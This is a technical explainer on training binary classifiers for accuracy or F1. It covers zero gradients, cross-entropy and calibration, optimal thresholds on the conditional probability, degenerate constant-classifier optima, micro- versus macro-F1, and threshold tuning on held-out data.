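# Training a classifier directly on accuracy or F1, and why the result can be trivial

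## What classifiers are scored on and what they are trained on

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. A positive case might be a patient with the disease being screened for, or a fraudulent payment. Most classifiers today are models with many adjustable weights. Developers train the model by setting its weights using cases whose true class they know, then score it on other such cases with a metric such as accuracy or F1.

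*Bridging the Gap* (Tsoi, Candon and colleagues, 2022) describes the common practice of training a neural network on cross-entropy, which involves no yes-or-no predictions, and then judging it on accuracy or F1. One reason developers don't train on accuracy or F1 directly is that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot work with either metric as it stands. Another is that people who get around this obstacle sometimes end up with a constant classifier, which gives every case the same answer. A classifier that labels every case negative can have excellent accuracy even though it finds no positive cases.

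### The confusion matrix and the metrics

Every prediction on a case with a known label lands in one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Predicted negative | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The abbreviations also stand for the number of cases in each cell, and the metrics are fractions of these counts:

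- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all predictions that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive predictions that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A classifier with precision 1 and recall 0.02 has an F1 of about 0.04, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.51.

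*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) illustrates the trouble with accuracy using 100 cases, 95 negative and 5 positive. A classifier that always predicts "negative" is right 95% of the time but useless. A second classifier predicts "positive" for eight cases and is right about four of them. It has TP = 4, FP = 4, FN = 1 and TN = 91, so its accuracy is also 95%. Their F1 scores differ, at 0 for the first classifier and 8/13, or about 0.62, for the second.

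F1 does this only because the rare class is labelled "positive". The formula leaves out true negatives, so the score can change when the two class names are swapped, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. In the example with 100 cases, the swap raises the useful classifier's F1 to 182/187 and the useless one's to 190/195. Both are about 0.97, but the useless classifier's score is slightly higher.

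### The screening example

In an example screening programme, 200 of 10,000 cases are positive. The prevalence (π), which is the share of cases that are truly positive, is therefore 2%. The model receives features x for each case, such as age and test results, which sort the cases into three groups. It can distinguish between the groups but not between cases in the same group.

| Group | Cases | η | Positive cases |
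|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 0.005 | 45 |
| B | 800 | 0.10 | 80 |
| C | 200 | 0.375 | 75 |
| All | 10,000 | | 200 |

*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) uses η(x) for the conditional probability, which is the true probability that a case with features x is positive. Training doesn't change η(x), because it depends only on the cases and their features. In group C, 75 of the 200 cases are positive, but the features don't show which 75, so even a perfect model has to treat all 200 alike.

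A model normally gives each case a score between 0 and 1, then predicts positive if the score is at or above a threshold and negative if it is below. Developers often leave the threshold at 0.5, although the best threshold depends on the metric.

In the screening example, the all-negative classifier has TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 200 and TN = 9,800. Its accuracy is 98% and its recall is 0/200 = 0. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so a value has to be set by convention. In the Python library scikit-learn, *precision_score* returns 0 with a warning by default, and users can change this value. Lightning AI's *Precision* also returns 0, according to its documentation. But *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (Peng, Travadi and colleagues, 2025) sets the value to 1. One problem it studies is how to maximize recall while keeping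 precision above a required level, and under this convention a classifier that flags nobody trivially meets the requirement.

F1 needs no such convention here. Lipton and colleagues note that the harmonic-mean formula is undefined when there are no true positives, but the formula in counts still gives 0/(0 + 0 + 200) = 0. Scikit-learn's *f1_score* uses the formula in counts, so it needs a default only when TP, FP and FN are all zero, which can happen only if the data contain no positive cases.

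### Accuracy is an average over cases and F1 is not

Accuracy is the mean of per-case scores, 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so no case affects what another contributes. F1 can't be broken down this way because its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of truly positive cases plus the number of flagged cases, and both are totals over the whole dataset. Mao and colleagues describe metrics of this type as a ratio of two expected losses, whereas most theory of training deals with a single expected loss.

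Suppose two clinics each have 100 patients, 5 of them positive. The classifier flags eight patients in the first clinic, as described above, and nobody in the second. Accuracy is 95% in each clinic and for the two together. F1 is 0.62 in the first clinic and 0 in the second, so the mean is 0.31. But the pooled counts are TP = 4, FP = 4 and FN = 6, which give an F1 of 8/18, or 0.44.

Each additional true positive also raises F1 by less than the one before, if the number of false positives stays fixed. With 200 positive cases in the data and no false positives, the first true positive raises F1 from 0 to 2/201, a gain of about 0.010. The 101st raises it from 0.667 to 0.671, less than half as much. Lipton and colleagues describe F1 as concave in the number of true positives when the number of false positives is fixed. Accuracy is linear, so each additional true positive in the screening example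 raises it by the same 1/10,000.

F1 is awkward for training because developers rarely run a whole dataset through the model at each step. They use small random batches and rely on the average over batches to represent the whole dataset. This works for accuracy, but batches give a biased estimate of F1, as Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge. At a prevalence of 2%, about 36% of random batches of 50 cases contain no positive case, and in those batches F1 is either 0 or undefined whatever the model predicts.

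### Why the slope is zero

A more serious obstacle than biased batches affects accuracy as much as F1, and it comes from how gradient descent works. For each weight w, gradient descent computes the partial derivative ∂L/∂w, the slope that describes how the loss L responds to a tiny change in w. It then replaces w with w − α · ∂L/∂w, where α is a small step size, and repeats this many times. The correction is larger when the slope is steeper, and w doesn't change at all when the slope is zero.

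Suppose now that L is the error rate, one minus accuracy. A positive case has a score of 0.30 and the threshold is 0.5, so the prediction is wrong. A tiny change in a weight w raises the score to 0.301. This is an improvement, but the prediction is still negative, so the four counts and the error rate stay the same. The same holds for every other case unless its score is exactly at the threshold. Hence ∂L/∂w = 0. "Gradient descent will go nowhere," as Grosse writes in the lecture notes *Training a Classifier*, because the update leaves w unchanged.

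Tsoi and colleagues trace the problem to the step function that turns a score into a prediction. The function equals 0 below the threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards, so its slope is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. TP is the sum of this function over the positive cases, FP is its sum over the negative cases, and FN and TN follow by subtraction. Any metric that uses only these four counts, including F1, therefore has the same defect. A graph of such a metric against a weight consists of flat sections separated by jumps.

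Here, a zero slope gives no information about whether the classifier is good, although it usually marks a minimum and so a good place to stop. The all-positive classifier in the screening example has an accuracy of only 2%, and its slope is also zero as long as no score is at the threshold. This problem is specific to gradient descent, and other ways of optimising can avoid it. If only one threshold needs adjusting, a developer can try every value and keep the best. Grosse mentions that reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from a reward, can minimise the error rate directly, though far less efficiently than gradient descent minimises a smooth loss.

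### Cross-entropy as the usual substitute

Developers usually minimise a differentiable function, called a surrogate loss, in place of the metric. For classifiers, the usual choice is cross-entropy. For a single case, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. If the model gives the positive class a probability of s, the loss is −log s for a positive case and −log(1 − s) for a negative one. The loss for a dataset is the mean over its cases, so the mean over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of it.

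Grosse compares cross-entropy with a simpler surrogate, half the squared difference between score and label. For a positive case, scores of 0.01 and 0.00001 have nearly the same squared-error loss, 0.49 and 0.50, but their cross-entropy losses are 4.6 and 11.5. When a model improves from the lower score to the higher, only cross-entropy falls by a useful amount.

The slopes differ even more. Most models compute an unbounded number z and convert it to a score with the logistic function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a label y of 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to z is s − y. A positive case with score 0.30 has a slope of −0.70, which pushes the score up, and a negative case with the same score has a slope of +0.30, which pushes it down. For squared error the slope is (s − y) · s · (1 − s), and the extra factor s · (1 − s) is tiny when s is near 0 or 1.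 In Grosse's example, a positive case has z = −5, which gives a score of about 0.0067, so the prediction is badly wrong. The slope is −0.0066 under squared error and −0.993 under cross-entropy, about 150 times as steep.

These pushes balance when the values of s − y sum to zero. Suppose the model gives every case in the screening example a score of 0.02. The 200 positive cases contribute −0.98 each, or −196 in total, and the 9,800 negative cases contribute +0.02 each, or +196 in total. A model that can only give every case the same score therefore settles at 0.02, the prevalence. If it can score the three groups separately, the pushes balance within each group, and the scores settle at 0.005, 0.10 and 0.375, the three values of η.

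For any case with conditional probability η, the expected cross-entropy of a score s is −η log s − (1 − η) log(1 − s). Its derivative with respect to s is zero only at s = η, where the loss is at its minimum. In group C, where η = 0.375, the expected loss is 0.66 at a score of 0.375, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.73 at 0.01. A loss is called proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring the quality of probability estimates, lists cross-entropy among the standard proper losses.

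### Calibration

Minimizing cross-entropy yields the true probabilities given an ideal model and unlimited data. In practice, a score of 0.3 may not behave like a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the cases with score 0.3 are positive. In symbols, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the score and Y the label. Berta and colleagues report that classifiers often fail this condition right after training. Deep neural networks in particular have tended to be over-confident, and later designs have only partly corrected this.

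A model can be calibrated without its scores matching the true conditional probabilities. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this distinction. The score is meant to estimate η(x), but the test of calibration compares it only with the frequency of positives among all cases that share the score. A model that gives all 10,000 screening cases a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, since 2% of them are positive, but it doesn't help identify which ones. A model that scores group A at 0.005 and merges B and C at 0.155 is also calibrated. So is the model that scores each group at its own η, and it is the only one of the three that uses all the information in the features.

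The usual measure of miscalibration is the average gap between a score and the frequency of positives at that score. This average can be misleadingly small when positives are rare. Because only 2% of screening cases are positive, a model that scores them all at 0 has a calibration error of just 0.02. In real data, few cases share exactly the same score, so analysts group neighbouring scores into bins, and scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low within a bin.

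The scikit-learn guide *Probability calibration* explains that losses such as cross-entropy reflect calibration, discriminative power (the ability to tell cases apart) and the randomness of the data. In the screening example, the mean cross-entropy is 0.098 for the model that scores everyone at 0.02 and 0.068 for the model that scores each group at its η. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from telling the groups apart. At a threshold of 0.5, neither model flags any cases, so their accuracy and F1 are identical despite this difference.

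### A degenerate optimum or a failed training run

A model has collapsed if training it for some metric produces a constant classifier, whatever the cause. What the developer should change depends on the cause.

A trivial result can be the fault of the metric itself. A metric has a degenerate optimum when a constant or otherwise useless classifier gets the best possible score. Recall is the clearest example because, as Peng and colleagues observe, a classifier that flags every case maximises it. Precision has a degenerate optimum at a classifier that flags nothing, if 0/0 counts as 1. A better optimiser would only reach such a classifier sooner, so the developer needs another metric or a second requirement, such as the minimum precision that Peng and colleagues impose when they maximise recall.

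In other cases the metric has a good optimum, but training never reaches it. For example, if a model trained on squared error with a logistic score starts with scores near 0.0067 for everyone, each missed positive produces a gradient about 1/150 as large as it would under cross-entropy, and the developer may well stop the run before the scores have moved far. Peng and colleagues describe a related difficulty with smooth approximations of the step function, including those used in soft F1, a version of F1 that uses scores in place of yes-or-no predictions. The more closely the smooth curve follows the step, the more of it is nearly flat, so the gradient vanishes again, and changing the metric would not fix that.

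The all-negative classifier cannot maximize F1 if the data contain at least one positive case, because its F1 is 0 and any classifier that correctly flags one case scores higher. If a model trained for F1 predicts all negatives, the cause must be the surrogate or the training run. The all-negative classifier may maximize accuracy, however. It is correct on 98% of the screening cases, and whether any other set of predictions does better depends on the values of η in the three groups.

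## Which predictions each metric rewards most

Before training a model, a developer can work out which predictions would score best on a metric. The developer imagines a model given η(x) for every case and determines which cases it should label positive. If the answer is none or all of them, the metric has a degenerate optimum on that data.

The calculation uses expected counts. If a rule flags a set of cases, its expected TP is the sum of η over the set and its expected FP is the sum of 1 − η. Because F1 is a ratio, the F1 of the expected counts differs slightly from the average F1 over many test sets. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that this gap closes as the test set grows. With 10,000 cases, it is small enough to ignore.

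### Why the best rule is a threshold on η

Suppose a rule flags a patient with η = 0.10 but not a patient with η = 0.375. Flagging the second patient instead of the first keeps the number of flagged patients the same, but raises expected TP and TN by 0.275 each and lowers expected FP and FN by the same amount. Any sensible metric therefore improves or stays the same. After enough of these swaps, the rule flags every patient above some value of η and no patient below it.

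Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, prove this for every metric that depends only on the confusion matrix and never gets worse when a wrong prediction becomes right. Their theorem makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed, but the best rule may have to choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold. In their example, the metric is TP × TN and every case has the same η. Both constant classifiers score zero, but the best rule is still a coin toss that flags each case with probability 1/2.

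In the screening example, thresholds on η leave four rules to compare, as long as each group is treated as a whole.

| Flagged groups | TP | FP | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.500 | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 125 | 97.5% | 0.681 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B and C | 155 | 845 | 91.1% | 0.844 | 0.155 | 0.775 | 0.258 |
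| A, B and C | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% | 0.500 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.039 |

With the same patients and probabilities in every row, accuracy is highest when the classifier flags nobody, F1 when it flags only C, balanced accuracy when it flags B and C, and recall when it flags everyone.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is an average over cases, so the best prediction can be chosen separately for each case. Flagging a case is right with probability η, and not flagging it is right with probability 1 − η. The best rule is therefore to flag if η ≥ 1/2, although either choice is equally good at exactly 1/2.

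The highest η in the screening example is 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the most accurate rule flags nobody. Flagging group C would correct 75 predictions but make 125 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 98.0% to 97.5%. Better training couldn't raise accuracy above 98.0%. That would require features that single out some patients with η above 1/2.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier leaves unflagged. In the screening example, flagging a case that has probability η of being positive adds η/200 to expected recall and subtracts (1 − η)/9,800 from expected specificity. For a prevalence of π, flagging is optimal if η/π ≥ (1 − η)/(1 − π), which simplifies to η ≥ π. The prevalence here is 0.02, so the rule flags groups B and C. One missed positive lowers balanced accuracy as much as 49 false positives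 do, because there are 49 times as many negative cases as positive ones.

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, write the same rule in terms of a density ratio, which is how many times as common a set of features is among positive cases as among negative ones. The ratio equals (1 − π)η / (π(1 − η)), and flagging every case with a ratio above 1 maximizes balanced accuracy. In the screening example, the ratio is about 0.25 for group A, 5.4 for B and 29 for C.

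The ratio describes the two classes separately, so it stays the same if the disease becomes rarer but otherwise looks the same. Holzmann and Klar regard this independence from prevalence as typically undesirable. If only 2 of 10,000 patients were positive, the best rule for balanced accuracy would still flag groups B and C. It would find 1.55 positive patients on average, along with about 860 false positives.

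### F1

For F1, the cases can't be considered one at a time. Lipton and colleagues therefore fix the decision for every case outside one small region, where all cases have the same η. Let tp, fp and fn be the counts from the cases outside the region, and let p and q be the expected numbers of positive and negative cases inside it.

1. If the rule flags the region, F1 is (2tp + 2p) / (2tp + 2p + fp + fn + q).
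2. If it doesn't, F1 is 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn + p).
3. Flagging is at least as good if the first expression is at least as large as the second. Multiplying out and cancelling gives p/q ≥ tp / (tp + fp + fn + p).
4. As the region shrinks, the p in the denominator vanishes. The right-hand side becomes J = tp / (tp + fp + fn), known as the Jaccard index.
5. Within the region, p/q = η/(1 − η). The condition η/(1 − η) ≥ J is the same as η ≥ J/(1 + J), and J/(1 + J) = tp / (2tp + fp + fn), which is half of F1.

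At the optimum, the rule is therefore to flag if η ≥ F\*/2, where F\* is the best achievable F1.

The factor of one half follows from the formula for F1, whose denominator is the number of positive cases plus the number of flagged cases. Flagging another m cases with probability η adds 2ηm to the numerator and m to the denominator, so the new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2η. It rises only if 2η is above the old F1. In the screening example, F1 starts at 0 with nobody flagged. Flagging group C, with 2η = 0.75, raises it to 0.375. Adding group B would lower it to 0.258, because 2η = 0.20 is below 0.375. Adding group A as well, with 2η = 0.01, would lower it to 0.039. The best F1 is therefore 0.375, and the threshold is half of that, 0.1875.

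The proof compares one region at a time, so it doesn't rule out a very different set of flags that scores higher. A theorem of Mao and colleagues about ratio metrics does. Since F\* is the best score, the expression 2TP − F\* × (positive cases + flagged cases) is at most zero for every rule and exactly zero for the best one. Each flagged case adds 2η − F\* to the expression, and the rest is constant. The expression is therefore largest when the rule flags every case with 2η above F\* and none with 2η below it.

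The threshold and F\* depend on each other, but one equation determines both. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, proves that exactly one threshold θ satisfies θπ = E[max(η − θ, 0)], and that this θ is F\*/2. In the screening example, if θ lies between 0.10 and 0.375, only group C contributes to the right-hand side. Multiplying both sides by 10,000 then gives 200θ = 200(0.375 − θ), so θ = 0.1875, as before.

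Chzhen also derives how much F1 a rule loses compared with the best one. For the usual F1, the loss is twice the sum of |η − θ| over all cases that the rule treats differently from the best rule, divided by the number of positive cases plus the number that the rule flags. The rule that flags B and C differs from the best rule on the 800 cases in B. Each is 0.0875 from the threshold, so the sum is 70 and the loss is 2 × 70/1,200 = 0.117, the difference between 0.375 and 0.258. Mistakes on cases close to the threshold therefore lower F1 only a little.

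Because the threshold is half the best F1 for the whole dataset, the right decision for one patient can depend on which other patients are in it. Lipton and colleagues call this the batch observation. Suppose another hospital takes over the 200 patients in group C. Of the remaining 9,800 patients, 125 are positive, and flagging group B gives an F1 of 160/925, or 0.173. The threshold falls to 0.086, so the best rule now flags group B, which it didn't before, even though η for those patients is still 0.10.

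F1 never exceeds 1, so its threshold never exceeds 1/2. Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022), in *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, prove that the best rule for accuracy never flags more cases than the best rule for F1. They study medical images, where each pixel is a case, annotators disagree about the outlines of organs, and F1 goes by the name of Dice. They also find exact limits on the share of cases that an optimal rule can flag at a given prevalence:

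- For accuracy, the share lies between max(2π − 1, 0) and min(2π, 1).
- For F1, it lies between π² and 1.

With 200 positives among 10,000 cases, the rule that maximizes accuracy flags between 0 and 400 cases, and the rule that maximizes F1 flags between 4 and 10,000. The exact numbers depend on the distribution of η.

### Recall, precision and the scores between them

Flagging everyone maximises recall. Precision is the average η of the flagged cases, and an average can't be higher than its highest member, so a rule maximises precision by flagging only cases with the highest η. In the screening example, the best possible precision is 0.375, and a rule achieves it by flagging all of group C or just one patient in it. A classifier that flags a single group C patient among 10,000 therefore achieves the maximum precision, although its expected recall is about 0.2% and it is nearly as useless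 as a constant classifier.

Ye and colleagues describe precision and recall as the two ends of a family of scores, Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / (β² × positive cases + flagged cases). Setting β = 0 gives precision, β = 1 gives F1, and Fβ approaches recall as β grows. For the whole family, the weighted-average argument gives a threshold of F\*β/(1 + β²), where F\*β is the best achievable Fβ. In the screening example, flagging only C gives an F2 of 0.375, flagging B and C gives 0.431, and flagging everyone gives 0.093. The threshold is 0.431/5 = 0.086, which is just low enough to include group B.

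Holzmann and Klar show how much this choice matters even when positives are common. They simulated 3,000 positive and 7,000 negative cases, estimated the probabilities once by logistic regression, and applied three thresholds:

| Threshold | Positives found | False positives | F1.5 | Matthews correlation | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.244 | 2,640 | 1,352 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.436 | 2,289 | 673 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
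| 0.636 | 1,879 | 329 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predictions and labels. Each threshold is best for one of the three metrics. Holzmann and Klar conclude that comparing metrics on a fixed confusion matrix is misguided, because optimising for each metric leads to a different confusion matrix.

### When a constant classifier is the optimum

The thresholds show exactly when a constant classifier gets the best score.

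| Metric | Flag if | All-negative is optimal | All-positive is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | η ≥ 1/2 | if η ≤ 1/2 for every case | if η ≥ 1/2 for every case |
| Balanced accuracy | η ≥ π | only if η = π for every case | only if η = π for every case |
| F1 | η ≥ F\*/2 | never, if positives exist | if η ≥ π/(1 + π) for every case |
| Recall | always | never, if positives exist | always |
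| Precision | η is the highest in the data | only if 0/0 counts as 1 | if η = π for every case, unless 0/0 counts as 1 |

The all-negative classifier maximizes expected accuracy exactly when η, the probability that a case is positive, never exceeds 1/2. Flagging a set of cases as positive changes the expected number of correct predictions by the sum of 2η − 1 over the set. If η never exceeds 1/2, this sum cannot be positive, so no set improves on all-negative. If some cases have η above 1/2, flagging only those cases does.

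Prevalence alone usually doesn't determine whether the best rule for accuracy flags nobody. If a blood test identified the 200 positive patients with certainty, the best rule would flag them, even though the prevalence is only 2%. If 40% of cases are positive but the features carry no information, every case has η = 0.4 and the best rule flags nobody. Prevalence rules out an all-negative optimum only when more than half of all cases are positive, because some η must then be above 1/2.

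The average of η over all cases is π. Unless every case has η = π, some cases have η above π and others below, and flagging only those above gives a balanced accuracy of more than 0.5. Both constant classifiers score 0.5. A constant classifier is therefore optimal for balanced accuracy only if the features carry no information about the label, in which case every rule scores 0.5.

The all-negative classifier is never optimal for F1 if the data contain a positive case. If they contain none, its F1 is 0/0. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) set this value to 1 in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, so all-negative is the best classifier on such data. This choice can matter when developers average F1 over small batches, which may contain no positives, but not when they compute F1 over a whole dataset that contains some.

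Flagging every case maximizes F1 exactly when η is never below π/(1 + π). Flagging everyone gives a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is F = 2π/(1 + π). If F is the best achievable F1, the optimal threshold is F/2 = π/(1 + π), and no case can have η below it. Conversely, suppose η is at least F/2 for every case. Leaving m cases unflagged then reduces the numerator of F1 (twice the expected true positives) by at least mF and the denominator (flagged cases plus expected positives) by exactly m, so F1 either stays at F or falls.

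This condition is stricter when positives are rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, η must be at least 0.0196 for every case, so even the lowest-risk patients must be almost as likely to be positive as the average patient. Group A, at 0.005, is far below this minimum. At a prevalence of 50%, the minimum is only 1/3. Suppose half the cases have η = 0.35 and the other half have η = 0.65. A classifier that flags only the second half has an accuracy of 65% and an F1 of 0.65. A classifier that flags everyone has an accuracy of only 50% but a higher F1, 0.667. The best rule for F1 therefore ignores the features, even though they are informative.

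On the same data, the classifier with the best accuracy can flag nobody while the one with the best F1 flags everyone. In Chzhen's example, η = 1/2 everywhere and every F1-optimal classifier flags everyone. If η is 0.49 everywhere instead, flagging nobody maximizes accuracy at 51% but gives an F1 of 0, while flagging everyone maximizes F1 at 0.66.

If the features separate the classes perfectly, a constant classifier can't maximize accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1. Every η is then 0 or 1, so flagging the cases with η = 1 produces no errors and scores 1 on all three metrics, while a constant classifier gets one class entirely wrong and scores below 1. Degenerate optima of these metrics therefore come from uncertainty about individual cases, and class imbalance only makes them more likely. Recall and precision allow useless classifiers to tie with the perfect one even when the classes are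 perfectly separable, because flagging everyone achieves a recall of 1 and flagging a single case with η = 1 achieves a precision of 1.

### Features that carry no information

Lipton and colleagues prove separately that if a classifier gives every case the same score, the F1-optimal decision is to flag every case. Suppose a dataset has n cases, a of them positive, and the rule flags c cases. Since all cases have the same score, it doesn't matter which ones are flagged, and the expected number of true positives is cπ, where π = a/n. The expected F1 is therefore 2cπ/(a + c). Its derivative with respect to c is 2πa/(a + c)², which is always positive, so flagging another case always raises the expected F1.

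F1 rises as the rule flags more cases because recall grows while precision stays at π. The last flags add very little, however. With 200 positives among 10,000 cases, flagging a random half gives an expected F1 of 0.0385, and flagging all of them gives 0.0392. Flagging every case is optimal, but training would get very little signal to move there from flagging half.

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, turn calculations like this into a baseline. Their classifier ignores the features and flags a random sample, and they choose the sample size that gives the best expected score on the metric in question. For accuracy, this means predicting the more common class. For F1 and recall it means flagging everyone, while for balanced accuracy every sample size gives 1/2. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), a follow-up, contains a proof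 that no other classifier that ignores the features beats this baseline, for any metric that doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

A trained model can score below the baseline of predicting the positive class for every case. In a dataset of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, 139 have the disease, so predicting disease for everyone gives an F1 of 0.629. When van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on this dataset with default settings, the decision tree and the nearest-neighbour model scored below the baseline on F1-type metrics. Neither model had been trained for F1, but a reader who saw an F1 of 0.6 without the baseline might have thought it respectable.

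F1 can still reward a classifier for always answering "yes" when the classes are balanced. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which describes an AI agent for detecting artistic influence, reports that on a benchmark with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, such a classifier gets an F1 of 66.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. No classifier that ignores the input can expect a higher F1 on this benchmark. The paper's claim that F1 on a balanced benchmark no longer rewards a bias towards "yes" therefore holds only if readers compare each F1 with 66.7% instead of with zero.

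### Optima that are almost all-negative

The F1 optimum always includes some positive predictions, but it may include very few. Holzmann and Klar calculate what happens when the features of the two classes follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. As the prevalence falls, so does the recall of the F1-optimal rule:

| Prevalence | Recall of the F1-optimal rule |
|---|---|
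| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier with the highest possible F1 misses 97% of the positive cases. A model trained for F1 that flags hardly anyone may therefore be optimal. The developer can tell only by comparing its F1 with F\*, the highest possible F1, or with an estimate of F\* based on the model's probabilities.

Balanced accuracy leads to the opposite extreme in this example. The rule that maximizes it finds 69% of the positive cases at every prevalence, but it also flags 31% of the negative ones. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that means about 3,100 false positives among 10,000 cases, which contain one positive on average. Holzmann and Klar propose modified versions of F1 and the Matthews correlation with an adjustable parameter that caps the threshold on the density ratio. The developer still has to choose this parameter, which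 amounts to deciding how many false positives a true positive is worth.

### Many labels: micro-F1 and macro-F1

Some classifiers assign several labels to each case, such as topics to an article. Each label is a separate yes-or-no problem with its own confusion matrix, and there are two common ways to combine them. Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all labels and computes one F1 from the totals. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and takes the mean. The pooled F1 of 0.44 and the mean F1 of 0.31 for the two clinics described earlier differ in the same way.

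Lipton and colleagues show that for a rare label with uninformative features, micro-F1 is highest if the classifier never predicts the label, and macro-F1 is highest if it always does. This is because the two averages set thresholds differently. Under macro-F1, each label has its own threshold, which is half the best F1 for that label. If the features carry no information, every case has probability π, the label's base rate, and the threshold is π/(1 + π). This is below π, so the classifier predicts the label for every case. Under micro-F1, all labels share one threshold, which is half the best overall score. If performance on the common labels is good, this threshold is above the rare label's probability, so the classifier never predicts that label.

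Suppose that 10 articles in a collection of 10,000 have a certain rare label, and that the predictions for all other labels add up to 3,000 true positives, 2,000 false positives and 2,000 false negatives.

| Predictions for the rare label | F1 for this label | Micro-F1 over all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.599 |
| Always | 0.002 | 0.301 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.601 |

Predicting the label for every article halves micro-F1, while perfect predictions raise it by only about 0.001. A developer who optimises micro-F1 therefore has almost no reason to improve the model on rare labels. Macro-F1 gives rare labels a lot of weight. Lipton and colleagues consider a classifier that always predicts both of two labels, which have prevalences of 0.5 and 0.1. The F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.18, so macro-F1, their mean, is 0.42. Perfect predictions on the common label would raise macro-F1 to 0.59, compared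 with 0.83 for the rare label.

They observed the all-positive optimum in practice when assigning biomedical articles subject terms from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary with 26,853 labels. Their model was a linear regression on the words in titles and abstracts. They compressed the word data to speed up training and prevent overfitting, but compression can erase the signal of very rare words. They then chose thresholds to maximise micro-F1 or macro-F1.

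The predictions for micro-F1 looked normal. Under macro-F1, the model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", "Penicillanic Acids" and "Phosphinic Acids", to more than a third of the test articles. It predicted "Platypus" 980 times, nearly as often as "Middle Aged", which it predicted 1,028 times. The threshold for "Humans" was 0.458, half its best F1 of 0.916. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.00047, so its threshold was 0.00023, and any article that scored even slightly higher got the label.

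These predictions followed correctly from the metric but added almost nothing to the score. An F1 of 0.00047 on one of 26,853 labels adds less than 0.00000002 to macro-F1. Lipton and colleagues point out that if "Platypus" had been the only label, its low F1 would have kept anyone from using the system. In an average over thousands of labels, the good results on common terms hid this low score.

When each case has exactly one of several classes, micro-F1 has the same weakness as accuracy. Every wrong prediction counts as a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true one, so total FP equals total FN and micro-F1 reduces to accuracy. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) tests models that predict whether people want a room to be warmer or cooler. On one of its two datasets, always predicting the most common class gave a higher micro-F1 than any of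 the models that group similar people together. On the other, it scored about the same as those models.

The problem with these models showed in their macro-F1 scores, which on both datasets were below 0.33, the score of uniformly random guesses. The paper attributes the low scores to overfitting to the most common class, with some models never predicting at least one of the others, and to classes that were often missing from the test data.

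## Fitting probabilities first and choosing the threshold afterwards

The best rule for accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1 is a threshold on η, and minimizing cross-entropy produces good estimates of η. The simplest way to optimize one of these metrics is therefore to train on cross-entropy, then use the metric only to choose the threshold.

### The procedure

The developer divides the labelled cases into a training set and three held-out sets, which play no part in training.

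1. Train the model on the training set by minimizing cross-entropy.
2. On the first held-out set, check whether the scores are calibrated, and correct them if they aren't. If only 10% of the cases with scores near 0.2 are positive, for example, the correction turns 0.2 into 0.1.
3. On the second held-out set, compute the metric at every candidate threshold and keep the best one.
4. On the third held-out set, report the metric at that threshold.

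The search in step 3 takes little compute. Predictions change only when the threshold passes a case's score, so Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues use the scores as candidate thresholds in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*. With 2,000 cases, the search requires computing F1 about 2,000 times, without any retraining.

Step 4 needs fresh data because the winning threshold won partly by luck, so its score on the second set is too high on average. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) lists reporting scores on the tuning data as one of three flaws that help explain why published F1 scores on one credit-card fraud dataset range from about 0.70 to above 0.98.

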